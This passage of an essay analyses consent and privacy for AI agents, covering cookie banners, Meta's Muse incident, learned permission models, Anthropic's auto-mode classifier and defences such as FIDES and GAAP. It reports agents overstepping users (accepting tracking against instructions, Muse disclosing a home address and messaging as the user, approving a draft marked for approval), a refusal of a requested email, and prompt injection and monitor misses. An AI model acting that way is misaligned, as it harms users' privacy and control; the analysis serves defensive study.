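| Neutral | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequences of accepting explained | 24.6% | 2.8% |

Banner design therefore influences agents as well as people. If the researchers divided the trials about evenly between designs, the top two rows account for nearly two thirds of the times that agents disobeyed. The banner with no option to decline is a special case, because an agent could obey the user only by giving up on the page or finding a way around the banner. But even with a neutral banner, one in twenty answers went against the user's explicit wishes.

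The six models in the study differed widely. When instructed to deny consent, GPT-4o-mini accepted in 46.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 1.8%. These models are old by now, and newer ones may well do better. But an agent can visit far more websites than a person would, and even at a rate of 1.8%, it would accept 18 of every thousand banners against the user's instruction.

The websites would probably record each of these as the user's own choice. Saito and colleagues doubt that such consent meets the GDPR's standard, since nobody informed the user and she made no specific choice. However, tracking systems often treat the recorded consent as permission even when it is legally invalid. She would also have trouble reversing an answer she never knew about, because websites tend to make the setting for changing it hard to find.

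### Meta's Muse and a home address

As an experiment, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, handle the buyers for a keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace. According to Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Muse agreed on a deal in September, arranged a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, all without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

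Meta said it was investigating. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported at the time that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had. Either the system failed to enforce Robb's answer or his answer covered something he had not foreseen, and the buyer would have turned up at his door either way.

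Sellers on Marketplace often give buyers an address, but they normally decide when to share it and know that someone is coming. In terms of contextual integrity, Muse's disclosure matched an ordinary flow on four of five parameters, including the data and the recipient, but violated the fifth, the terms on which sellers share their addresses. A permission such as "may share address with buyers" would not have prevented this, but "ask me before you arrange a visit" would have, if Muse had obeyed it.

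Strict limits can also leave the user worse off. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes an agent that may pay a holding deposit on a flat and send only the documents that the application requires. It pays the deposit, which the user loses if the application fails. The letting agency's own agent then asks for more data than the user has allowed. The system correctly blocks the transfer, but it then stops, and the user loses her deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided that the extra data was worth sharing.

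In both stories, the user needed to be asked at one particular moment. Zhou and Zhang recommend that agents group related steps under one approval and ask again only when a request goes beyond that approval or might do so. Robb would then have answered one prompt about a visit, and the flat hunter one about a document, instead of a prompt at every step. This works only if the software correctly recognises when a request exceeds the user's permission. Prompt injection can defeat it by causing transfers that the user is never asked about, and *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) explains why some of these failures are hard to prevent.

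### What withdrawing permission can undo

Withdrawing permission stops future transfers but leaves earlier copies in place, so how much it achieves depends on how far the task has got.

If the user changes her mind before the assistant opens her mail, the letter stays where it is. If the assistant has already read the letter and saved a summary, cutting off its access to her mail does not delete the summary, so the system also has to control what the assistant does with stored data. If the assistant has already sent a request to another service, that service may still carry it out, because cancelling the assistant's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted, as Zhou and Zhang note. Changing a setting also cannot recall a message that the employer has received.

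Sometimes it is unclear which stage the task has reached. If the connection fails just after the assistant sends the letter, the assistant may get no confirmation of whether it arrived. Withdrawing permission then prevents another attempt, but the user still doesn't know whether the company has her letter. To find out, the system would have to check with the company.

An agent can also collect a lot of data before the user reconsiders. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to someone's credit card account would read every past transaction within seconds. The user could disconnect the account later, but there would be "no taking back" what the agent had seen. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, can share memory with ChatGPT. Turning off sharing does not automatically delete what an agent has already received, although users can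 ask OpenAI to delete their personal information.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a fuller form of withdrawal that would cancel the agent's credentials, stop any pending actions and, where the law provides for it, require the company to delete the data or limit how long it keeps it. The user should be able to do all this without closing her account.

She also needs to be able to cancel one task and leave the others running. In the picnic example, Chen and colleagues want the woman to be able to say "Cancel the picnic planning" and end every permission granted for it. OAuth's standard method revokes one token, or digital key, at a time and doesn't record which tokens belong to which task, so developers would have to keep that record themselves. Without it, a user who wants to withdraw permission for the hospital letter may have to disconnect her mail entirely.

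### Logs, stop buttons and revocable connections

Vendors can reply that a user doesn't have to get every decision right at setup because she can supervise the agent over time, much as people supervise an employee. She can read a log of what it did, stop it if something looks wrong, and disconnect any account she no longer wants it to use.

There is much truth in this. People learn what an agent does by using it, and they can discover from a log that a permission was broader than they thought. Suppose an assistant sends one unwanted document to an outside company every week. If the user checks the log every four weeks and disconnects the service when she sees the problem, the company receives four documents in a year instead of 52. A more carefully worded prompt at setup might not have prevented as many of these disclosures.

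But those four documents have already been sent, and if the hospital letter was one of them, preventing the other 48 transfers helps little. Supervision suits mistakes that are small, repeated or reversible. A stop button also requires someone to be watching, and much of an agent's appeal is that it can work unattended. Robb could have stopped Muse at any time, but he learned of the pickup only after the buyer had arrived.

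*Delegation Rights* calls for a log of what the agent did, when, and under which authorisation. Such a log would have shown Robb whether Muse had acted within his permissions. To help with the hospital letter, it would also have to list each company that received the letter, including the image service. Even then, it could cover only what left the user's side, and she would have to rely on the recipients for any account of what happened to the letter afterwards.

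## Delegation: letting software answer for the user

A user who can't foresee an agent's steps and doesn't want a prompt for each one could use delegated consent. She would authorise software to accept or refuse later requests on her behalf, within limits she knows about.

With delegated consent, software decides whether the agent may send the hospital letter when the agent tries to send it, and it has the user's authority to do so. A standing grant differs because she has already given the answer herself. If she chose "always allow" for mail, nobody makes a new decision when the letter comes up. A default is the developer's choice, and it applies when she has given no answer. A prediction of what she would say can be right without giving anyone permission.

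Existing systems differ in how much they let software decide. A preference signal repeats an answer that the user chose in advance. A learned model infers an answer from the user's past answers. A permission classifier checks whether the user's instructions cover what the agent is about to do.

### Preference signals

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a setting in some browsers and browser extensions. Once the user turns it on, the browser's requests for web pages include a signal that she doesn't want the site to sell or share her data. In California, businesses must treat the signal as a valid opt-out, so she doesn't have to find the opt-out page on every site.

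GPC leaves the software almost nothing to decide, so it works much like a standing refusal. Refusal can work this way because the user can turn down every company without knowing who they are. A signal giving consent to every company would be harder to defend, since the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed.

The EU has considered making signals of this kind part of its privacy law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Its Article 88b would have let people express their choices about tracking in machine-readable form, for example through the browser, instead of answering a banner on each site. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes it as the only proposal in the package not mainly intended to benefit companies, and reports that the Council, which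 represents the member states, moved to delete it after intensive lobbying.

The Council's text dropped the article on 18 June. In September, 19 organisations asked for its return, as Rijo (2026) reports in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*. They wanted signals to be binding for each company and each purpose, which would also help consent given through a signal count as specific.

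The Council left the article out of the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October. Its text would make websites wait four months after a refusal before they ask again, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) adds that the text would let companies develop and run AI systems with personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. As of December 2026, none of this is law. The European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council and the Commission, so the article could still return.

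A signal meaning "use my data for this task only" would rule out 36 of the 54 possible flows in the hospital-letter task if recipients obeyed it. But it could not settle whether the letter should go to a remote model at all, because that depends on what the letter contains.

### Rules that users write in advance

More detailed instructions could cover some of those decisions. In the experiment where 34 people approved or refused each of an agent's actions, Yan had another 35 people set four rules before the agent started. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, and people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

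The rules gave less protection than asking about every action. The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% in the group without rules. The main reason is that people set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask", which only postponed the decisions. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, while the other group approved 40%.

Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. For example, most people were happy to accept the agent's offer to phone the airport, though nobody had requested it. It is harder to explain why 19 of the 35 people who had set rules let the agent read private messages it didn't need, compared with 12 of the 34 who had set none. People who had set a rule may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed, because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later instead of assigning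 everyone at random.

The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but setting them up took time, so the experiment showed no reliable time saving overall. Yan describes the result as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to it.

Even when a user tells an agent never to do something, software has to interpret that rule. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as "send" and "delete". In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have.

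### A model that learns from past answers

If people don't want to write rules, software could infer their preferences from answers they have already given. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary future personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a tax program or a travel-booking service. They could choose to always share the data, never share it, or decide only for that time and have the assistant ask again.

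Wu and colleagues then built a model that combines two methods. A language model receives the user's past answers and details such as her age and how much she values privacy. A second program, similar to those that recommend films, finds people who answered as she did and uses their choices to predict hers.

| What the model could use | Share of requests it answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No past answers from this user | All | 66.9% |
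| Her answers to 1 to 4 tasks | All | 77.7% |
| Her answers to 4 to 16 tasks | All | 85.1% |
| The same, but only for predictions with high confidence | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because 5,244 of the 7,563 answers in the test were yes, and a program that always said yes would have been right 69.3% of the time. But that program would have shared everything people wanted to keep private, while the model without past answers shared about 31% of it.

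Accuracy also varied greatly between people, averaging 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. It was 49% for one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. Wijesekera and colleagues found the same weakness in first-use prompts on phones, which worked best for people who nearly always gave the same answer.

The model did poorly on some of the most sensitive data. It was right 59.1% of the time about payment details and 63.6% about employment details, both of which divided participants. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reused this study's answers, stresses how much people's choices depend on context. For example, someone might share her location with one app but not another.

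The test probably makes delegation look easier than it is. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers, because those tell an assistant what to do next time. But in more than half of the answers about data that a task needed, people had asked the assistant to check with them again. The 85.1% therefore applies only to decisions people were willing to settle in advance. The participants were also answering questions about an imaginary assistant, with none of their own data at risk.

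A model that learns from people's answers will learn their mistakes too. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. The model's accuracy measures how well it reproduces people's answers, including answers they might change if they understood the task better.

People can also describe their preferences in ordinary language. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) tested this with requests from phone apps and found that language models can reflect people's general judgement. That judgement is more useful to a typical user than to someone with an unusual reason for privacy, such as a patient afraid of losing her job.

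### Wrongly shared and wrongly withheld

A model with 85.1% accuracy gets about 30 of 200 decisions wrong, but that total doesn't show how often it shared something the user wanted to keep private. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the model shared data in 15.2% of the cases where people had refused and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where they had agreed.

The table applies those rates to two users. One would refuse as often as the people in the test did, and the other would refuse 60% of requests.

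| | Requests she would allow | Requests she would refuse | Wrongly withheld | Wrongly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in the test | 139 | 61 | About 21 | About 9 |
| Refuses 60% | 80 | 120 | About 12 | About 18 |

The model is about 85% accurate for both, yet it exposes the more private user's data twice as often.

Wrongly sharing data is a worse error than wrongly refusing to share it, because the user can't undo it and is less likely to notice it. If the model keeps learning from her corrections, most of them will therefore be about unnecessary refusals, and the model may gradually become more willing to share.

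A developer can reduce both errors by letting the model answer only when its confidence is high. At the stricter setting, it would handle about 52 of the 200 decisions and get three wrong. The user would still have to answer the other 148.

### Anthropic's permission classifier

The classifier in Claude Code, which Anthropic calls auto mode, judges whether the user's instructions authorise the agent's next action, rather than predicting what she would say. According to Anthropic, anything the agent decides to do that her prompt doesn't cover is unauthorised until she says otherwise.

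The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check by the classifier. These exemptions make sense if the main danger is damage to a computer, but they still leave a privacy risk. Although auto mode might stop an agent from passing the hospital letter to another company, the letter reaches Anthropic as soon as the model reads it.

For the remaining actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the exact commands that the agent is about to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Without this material, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail in a command came from.

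It then works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model processes the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested both stages at launch on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
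|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. That trade-off is questionable for personal data, where wrongly approving an action does more harm than wrongly blocking it. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses in a sample of 52. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%.

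In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes to a program, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence" and says it could not fix the problem by changing the classifier's instructions without losing more than it gained.

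The same mistake could easily happen with the hospital letter if the user had that morning approved sending a parcel notification to the same outside service.

In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow Claude Code in using auto mode by default. Auto mode is also stricter now. Its classifier has rules about where different kinds of confidential information may go, and it checks whether a destination is public or private. It is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

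Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after some of these changes. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 17% at launch, because the attacks were of a different kind.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But people chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The controlled test with paid testers is better evidence that the classifier catches more than inattentive people do. Neither comparison measured how well the classifier protects personal data.

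### Does a correct guess count as permission?

Suppose a hospital secretary has handled the user's letters for years and can predict perfectly which ones the user would agree to send to her employer. One day, the secretary sends a letter without asking. The user admits that she would have said yes, but she could still reasonably complain that the secretary didn't have her permission.

Now suppose that a month earlier she had told the secretary, "Deal with letters about my time off as you think I would." The secretary makes the same guess and sends the same letter, but this time the letter is authorised, because she had given the secretary the right to decide. Accuracy can't explain the difference, since the guess is equally accurate in both cases.

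Even in the first case, where the letter would have been sent either way, she loses the chance to decide differently. She may have quarrelled with her manager the night before, or she might have changed her mind if she'd had to say yes out loud. A prediction from past answers can't reflect something that has only just happened.

The second version of the story also contains the best reply to this argument. People often authorise others to decide for them. Someone who gives her brother power of attorney can be bound by choices she didn't foresee and would have made differently. By the same reasoning, a user could knowingly appoint a model that is right 85% of the time. If it then sent a letter she would have kept private, she would still have authorised it to make that bad decision.

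This reply holds only if the user appointed the software. In Michael and Roesner's test, the Claude chatbot's software approved an email draft even though the user had selected "Needs approval", so it acted as a delegate without being appointed. Making auto mode the default raises a milder form of the problem. Anthropic notifies users and lets them switch auto mode off, but if a user dismisses the notice, software will approve actions for her even though she never chose to let it.

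The user also needs a delegate that acts in her interest. A lawyer can't normally represent both parties to a deal. If the company that wants to train a model on her letter also runs the software that gives or refuses permission, she has left the decision to the other party.

Software needs much less authority to refuse than to agree. If the default is "no", a refusal leaves the user's data where it was. Michael and Roesner saw ChatGPT refuse to send an email they had asked it to send, because the text resembled a prompt injection. The refusal was inconvenient, but ChatGPT sent nothing to anyone without permission.

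### Which decisions people should keep

Wang and colleagues argue in a May 2026 position paper that people can't hand over these decisions completely. Users' requests are too imprecise to be a reliable standard for checking an agent's actions. Only the user knows some of the missing information, so even a perfect model couldn't supply it. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. A direct rule, such as limiting the agent to a single folder, avoids guessing what the user intended. Wang and colleagues also found that none of 21 agent products relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent.

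The last point is now weaker, because auto mode does roughly what Wang and colleagues said no product did, and it is the default for many users. It still prompts the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The case for direct rules is also weaker in practice, since most of Yan's participants chose "ask" when they could have made a firm rule.

The point about missing information is much harder to answer. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who emails an agent to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger. Perhaps only the user knows which, and more training would not tell the agent who belongs to her family.

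*Janus* is a system for comparing ways to involve users in decisions about an agent's permissions. Brigham and colleagues used it to test six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input can greatly improve privacy and security and that AI can make the decisions less tiring, but no design was best in every situation. Simulating users lets researchers compare many designs quickly, but simulated users behave only as the researchers expect people to. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one.

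Studies suggest which decisions users should keep for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that participants separated how much work an AI should do from who should make the important decisions. It suggests letting users hand over the work but keep approval at points they choose. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed cared whether an action was what they had wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could find out afterwards what had happened. Sending a medical letter to a new company is hard to undo and hard to trace afterwards, so the user should keep that decision, even if the software finds the letter on the phone.

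Wang and colleagues suggest that agents look for unclear points before starting a task, while the user is still thinking about it. The assistant could ask then whether her employer may know the reason for her absence, but it could not ask about her sister's illness until it had opened the email thread.

Some questions will therefore have to wait until the agent is working, and people may not answer them well even if the software picks the right ones. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a language model reviewed the 18 actions beforehand and passed 10 to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. The participants approved 46% of those seven. Their prompts used the same neutral descriptions as the other groups' prompts, so they had to work out for themselves which actions they had never asked for. A line such as "This was not part of your request" might have helped.

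## Protection that does not depend on a prompt

People often approve transfers they don't want, so an assistant also needs protections that limit the harm whatever the user taps. Some apply to the device that sends the hospital letter, some to the server that receives it, and legal limits apply to the company that holds the data afterwards.

### How PCC handles a letter

A language model can't work on an encrypted letter, so the server has to decrypt it. On an ordinary cloud service, the user depends on the company's promise not to read or keep the letter. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the original description of PCC, points out that staff can break such a promise by accident, for instance by copying users' data while backing up a server during an outage.

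PCC is meant to make such accidents technically impossible. If Siri AI sends the letter there, the process is roughly this:

1. The phone asks for servers and receives a short list. This exchange doesn't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides her IP address, so an attacker who controlled one server couldn't steer her letter to it.
2. Each server proves cryptographically which software it is running, a step known as attestation. The phone compares the proof with a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection.
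3. If the software matches an entry, the phone encrypts the letter so that only the servers it has checked can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. The server writes the draft, returns it and deletes the user's data. It has no general-purpose logging, and Apple's staff can't log in to it. Each restart also destroys the key to the server's storage, which makes anything left there unreadable.

Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it, and researchers can run a copy on their own Macs. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after it enters the log, so a new version could handle letters for that long before anyone outside Apple can examine it.

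Attestation also shows only which software a server runs, not whether that software is safe. In July, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) described a flaw that could undermine PCC's privacy guarantees. An outside researcher had found it with Apple's research tools, and Apple paid a $150,000 reward. The phone's check would probably not have caught the flaw, because it was in Apple's own approved software. But the flaw was found because outsiders could examine that software, which they can't do with most AI services.

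According to the security firm Trail of Bits in *PCC* (2024), the claim that PCC retains nothing can hold if the servers only answer requests, but not if they also train models, because training retains something of the data. Apple's description mentions only answering requests.

### What changed with Google Cloud

When PCC ran only in Apple's data centres, Apple designed the main chips as well as the software. The machines in Google Cloud use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip, so the user now relies on hardware from more companies. To limit the risk, Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every machine. For components that could leak data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one chip maker's dishonesty or carelessness should not be enough to make the phone trust a compromised machine.

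Apple promised researchers access to live machines and said it would update its security guide later in 2026.

The user still has to trust the chip makers, the software that Apple approves, and the phone that carries out the check. PCC also protects the letter only on its way to the model. It does not stop the assistant from then putting the diagnosis in the message to her employer.

### Google's Private AI Compute

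Google has built a similar system for its Pixel phones. The table compares PCC with that system's first release, as Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and an outside audit describe it.

| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When does the server discard the data? | After the reply | At the end of the session |
| Who checks the server's software? | The phone, against a public log | Google's internal systems, which then let the server use a key that the phone recognises |
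| What can the public inspect? | The software itself, within 90 days | Digital fingerprints of the software |

Google also planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, which would narrow the gap.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group for a 100-person-day review of the system. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee. Data could reach outsiders only if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by having its central system approve altered software that copies the data.

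They consider some power of this kind unavoidable, because the hardware has to process the data unencrypted, and methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for AI. Apple must have some of this power too. But Apple would have to enter the altered software in a public log before phones would send it any data, and the log entry would be evidence of the change.

### Keeping the letter on the device

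With an on-device-only setting, the user wouldn't have to trust a server or read a prompt. Apple offers no such setting for Apple Intelligence as a whole.

Keeping all processing on the phone limits what its features can do. Google's *Private AI Compute* gives two examples of what Pixel phones gain from the server. The Recorder app can summarise transcripts in more languages, and Magic Cue, which offers suggestions as people use the phone, makes more timely ones. These examples don't show how often a phone working alone would fail at a task.

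Keeping the hospital letter on the phone may reduce performance only slightly, since finding two dates is much easier than planning a trip. The phone could find the dates and write the message itself, or send only the dates to a remote model for drafting. A long letter in a language that the phone's model handles badly would be harder.

But local processing doesn't limit what the assistant can read. Klosowski accepts that the new Siri is arguably better at finding details on the phone, but notes that this requires deeper access. An assistant with that access can still put the wrong detail in an email.

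### Labels that stay with the data

Information-flow control can catch such mistakes. The system attaches a label to each piece of data and copies the label to anything made from that data. Before the agent sends something out, a fixed rule compares the label with the recipient. The rule doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so a hidden instruction can't create an exception.

Microsoft researchers built a system of this kind called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. One part of its label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, then

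{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

The strict rule allows a transfer only if every recipient is on the resulting list. Another part of the label records whether the data is trusted or could contain an attacker's instructions.

Suppose the hospital emailed the letter to the user. The letter's label would list only the hospital and the user as readers. If a planted instruction made the agent try to forward the letter to a stranger, the rule would block the transfer. It would also block a message telling her employer the diagnosis. But it would block a message with only the dates too, because the dates came from the letter and carry the same label.

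Someone therefore has to decide when to relax the rule. FIDES can allow a transfer that follows from the user's instructions, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. This exception would let the dates through, but it would also let the diagnosis through if the agent carelessly included it.

A more precise method is to restrict the form of the answer. In FIDES, a separate model with no tools can read a document and return only a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no. A developer could allow only two dates, so the answer could not include a diagnosis. Costa and colleagues did not include restricted answers in their main tests.

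FIDES also trusts the model and applies its rules when the agent calls a tool, so it wouldn't control the first transfer, from the phone to a remote model. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which treats the model's provider as one more recipient. The model writes a plan that refers to private data by name but doesn't see the data. Software on the user's computer then carries out the plan and checks each transfer against a table of data items and recipients. If the table doesn't cover a transfer, the software asks the user and saves her decision, unless she allows the transfer just once.

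GAAP would ask whether the model's provider may read the hospital letter, whether the image service may read it, and whether anything from it may go to her employer. Her answers wouldn't cover a different letter next month. But GAAP would probably describe the transfer to her employer as sharing the letter, even if the message contained only dates, unless she had stored the dates as a separate item. The table also doesn't record a purpose, so a saved "yes" for her employer would apply to any later task that used the same letter.

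### What the rules cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with planted attacks. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
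| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every attack that would have broken them, while 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules. The rules were supposed to stop many of the tasks that failed. For example, some banking tasks required the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works.

These results come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. GAAP blocked all seven kinds of attack they tried, and the protected agent completed two fewer of their 20 tasks than an unprotected one. It did about as well as the unprotected agent on AgentDojo and about 10% worse on a set of tasks with more unexpected steps. The larger drawbacks were that it cost 2.9 times as much to run and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28.

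For the two larger sets of tasks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every transfer, so the results don't count failures caused by a user refusing one.

Saving users' answers reduced GAAP's prompts from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. Conseca, a system by Tsai and Bagdasarian in which a model writes rules for each task, prompted users only 0.2 times per task. But five of the seven kinds of attack got past it at least once, so some of the prompts it avoided were evidently needed.

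Better planning can also reduce the number of prompts. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) told an agent about the rules so that it could take them into account when planning. With one model, the agent needed 19.2 approvals across AgentDojo, compared with 36.8 under FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks (73.2%, compared with 75.7%).

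Kolluri and colleagues' system lets a user vouch for an untrusted document once instead of approving each action based on it. They considered a similar shortcut for releasing private data but chose case-by-case approval instead, because whether to release something depends heavily on the situation.

### Limits that bind despite consent

Software on the user's phone can't control what a company does with a letter once the company can read it. The law can, although usually only after something has gone wrong.

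Two principles of the GDPR apply even when a person has consented. Purpose limitation means a company must state why it is collecting data and may not later use it in a way that conflicts with that purpose. Data minimisation means the company may use only the data it needs for that purpose. If the user sends her letter to get a draft, her consent doesn't entitle the company to copy the rest of her mailbox.

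A company can get around purpose limitation by asking for consent to a new purpose, so that principle still depends partly on the prompt. Data minimisation is a stronger protection, because a user's consent doesn't make data necessary for the company's purpose. But a company that defines its purpose broadly can claim to need more data.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in force since October 2025, goes further for sensitive data, including health data. Covered companies may collect or share such data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested, and they may not sell it. Consent doesn't lift either restriction. A company could read the hospital letter to write the message, but would struggle to justify training a model on it.

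Richards and Hartzog have proposed a broader duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with those people's interests. Under such a duty, an assistant's maker might have to try the phone's own model first if that model could do the job, even if the company would gain from receiving the letter.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal in 2019. They doubted that a company could be loyal to its users while its shareholders profited from those users' data. A law could require the company to put users first, but courts would still have to decide what counts as disloyal, and a user might learn of a breach only years later, if at all.

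### Who sets the limits, and who checks them

Replacing prompts with built-in protections gives more power to whoever designs them. Apple decides which software PCC may run, and someone has to write the labels for an agent's data and tools. Michael and Roesner found that label-based systems tend to give users little control, because people can often label their own request but not outside data or tools.

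But vendors also write consent prompts and decide when to show them, so relying on prompts wouldn't take this power away. Publishing the rules at least lets others criticise them. Stanley and colleagues suggest that a public community, rather than each service's owner, should write and check the descriptions of where a tool sends data. In GAAP, users build their own tables of permissions and can change them.

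Outside checks are also incomplete. Apple commissions regular audits of how it sets up and protects PCC's servers, but the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services that run on them. NCC Group's review of Google's system excluded the phone apps and the AMD technology that isolates data on some servers. A user who hears that auditors approved a system could easily assume they checked all of it.

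Even a partial audit can reveal faults that no user could find from a prompt. NCC Group found that, under particular conditions, message timing might identify users whose IP addresses the system was supposed to hide. It rated the flaw as hard to exploit, and Google replied that the large number of users makes such an attack difficult.

Fixed rules can also stop people from sharing what they want to share. The user might want her employer to know the diagnosis, perhaps because she needs lighter work when she returns, but a rule that keeps medical details from employers would block this. For a transfer like this, the rule could be a default that she can lift for one document and one recipient. This brings back a prompt, but only when her wishes differ from the default.

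Legal bans are harder to adjust. Under a law like Maryland's, a person can't trade access to her letters for a discount, even if she wants to. The best argument for overriding her wishes is that other people's wishes matter too, since her letters may describe, for example, her sister's illness. That argument is weaker for data that concerns only her.

### Asking only about a new recipient or use

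With these protections in place, an assistant could ask for consent only when data would go to a new recipient or serve a new use. Such prompts might meet the five conditions better, but this is largely inference, because none of the experiments described so far tested them on people over weeks of ordinary use.

**Attention** to prompts would probably improve, but perhaps not enough. GAAP averages 1.5 prompts per task, so someone who gave her assistant ten tasks a day would see 15 prompts. If a system like PCC made it unnecessary to ask about the model's provider, the average would fall to 0.8, or eight prompts a day. The students in Vance and colleagues' experiment became less careful even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. The number of prompts should fall further as GAAP saves more answers, though a user who keeps trying new services would keep getting them.

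In Yan's experiment, people did no better at refusing excessive actions when software had shortened the list for them, which is another reason for caution. This is only an indirect test, because the software didn't select actions based on whether the recipient was new, and the session was too short for anyone to get used to the prompts.

**Understanding** should be easier. A prompt could say, "This company has not received your medical letters before." If the law or the server's design already prevented storage and training, the user would have less to learn about the recipient.

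Showing fewer prompts would not by itself make users freer to refuse. That freedom depends on whether the screen makes the accept and refuse buttons equally prominent and whether the assistant can do the task another way, such as with the phone's own model.

**Scope** would improve more for recipients than for uses. The phone can detect that a company is new, but not that a familiar company has started using old letters to train a model. The company would have to announce that change, and the law would have to require it to ask for consent.

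The gain seems most certain for enforcement, because a fixed rule can hold back the letter until the user answers and apply a refusal every time. If the server also deletes each request, no copy remains when the user withdraws permission.
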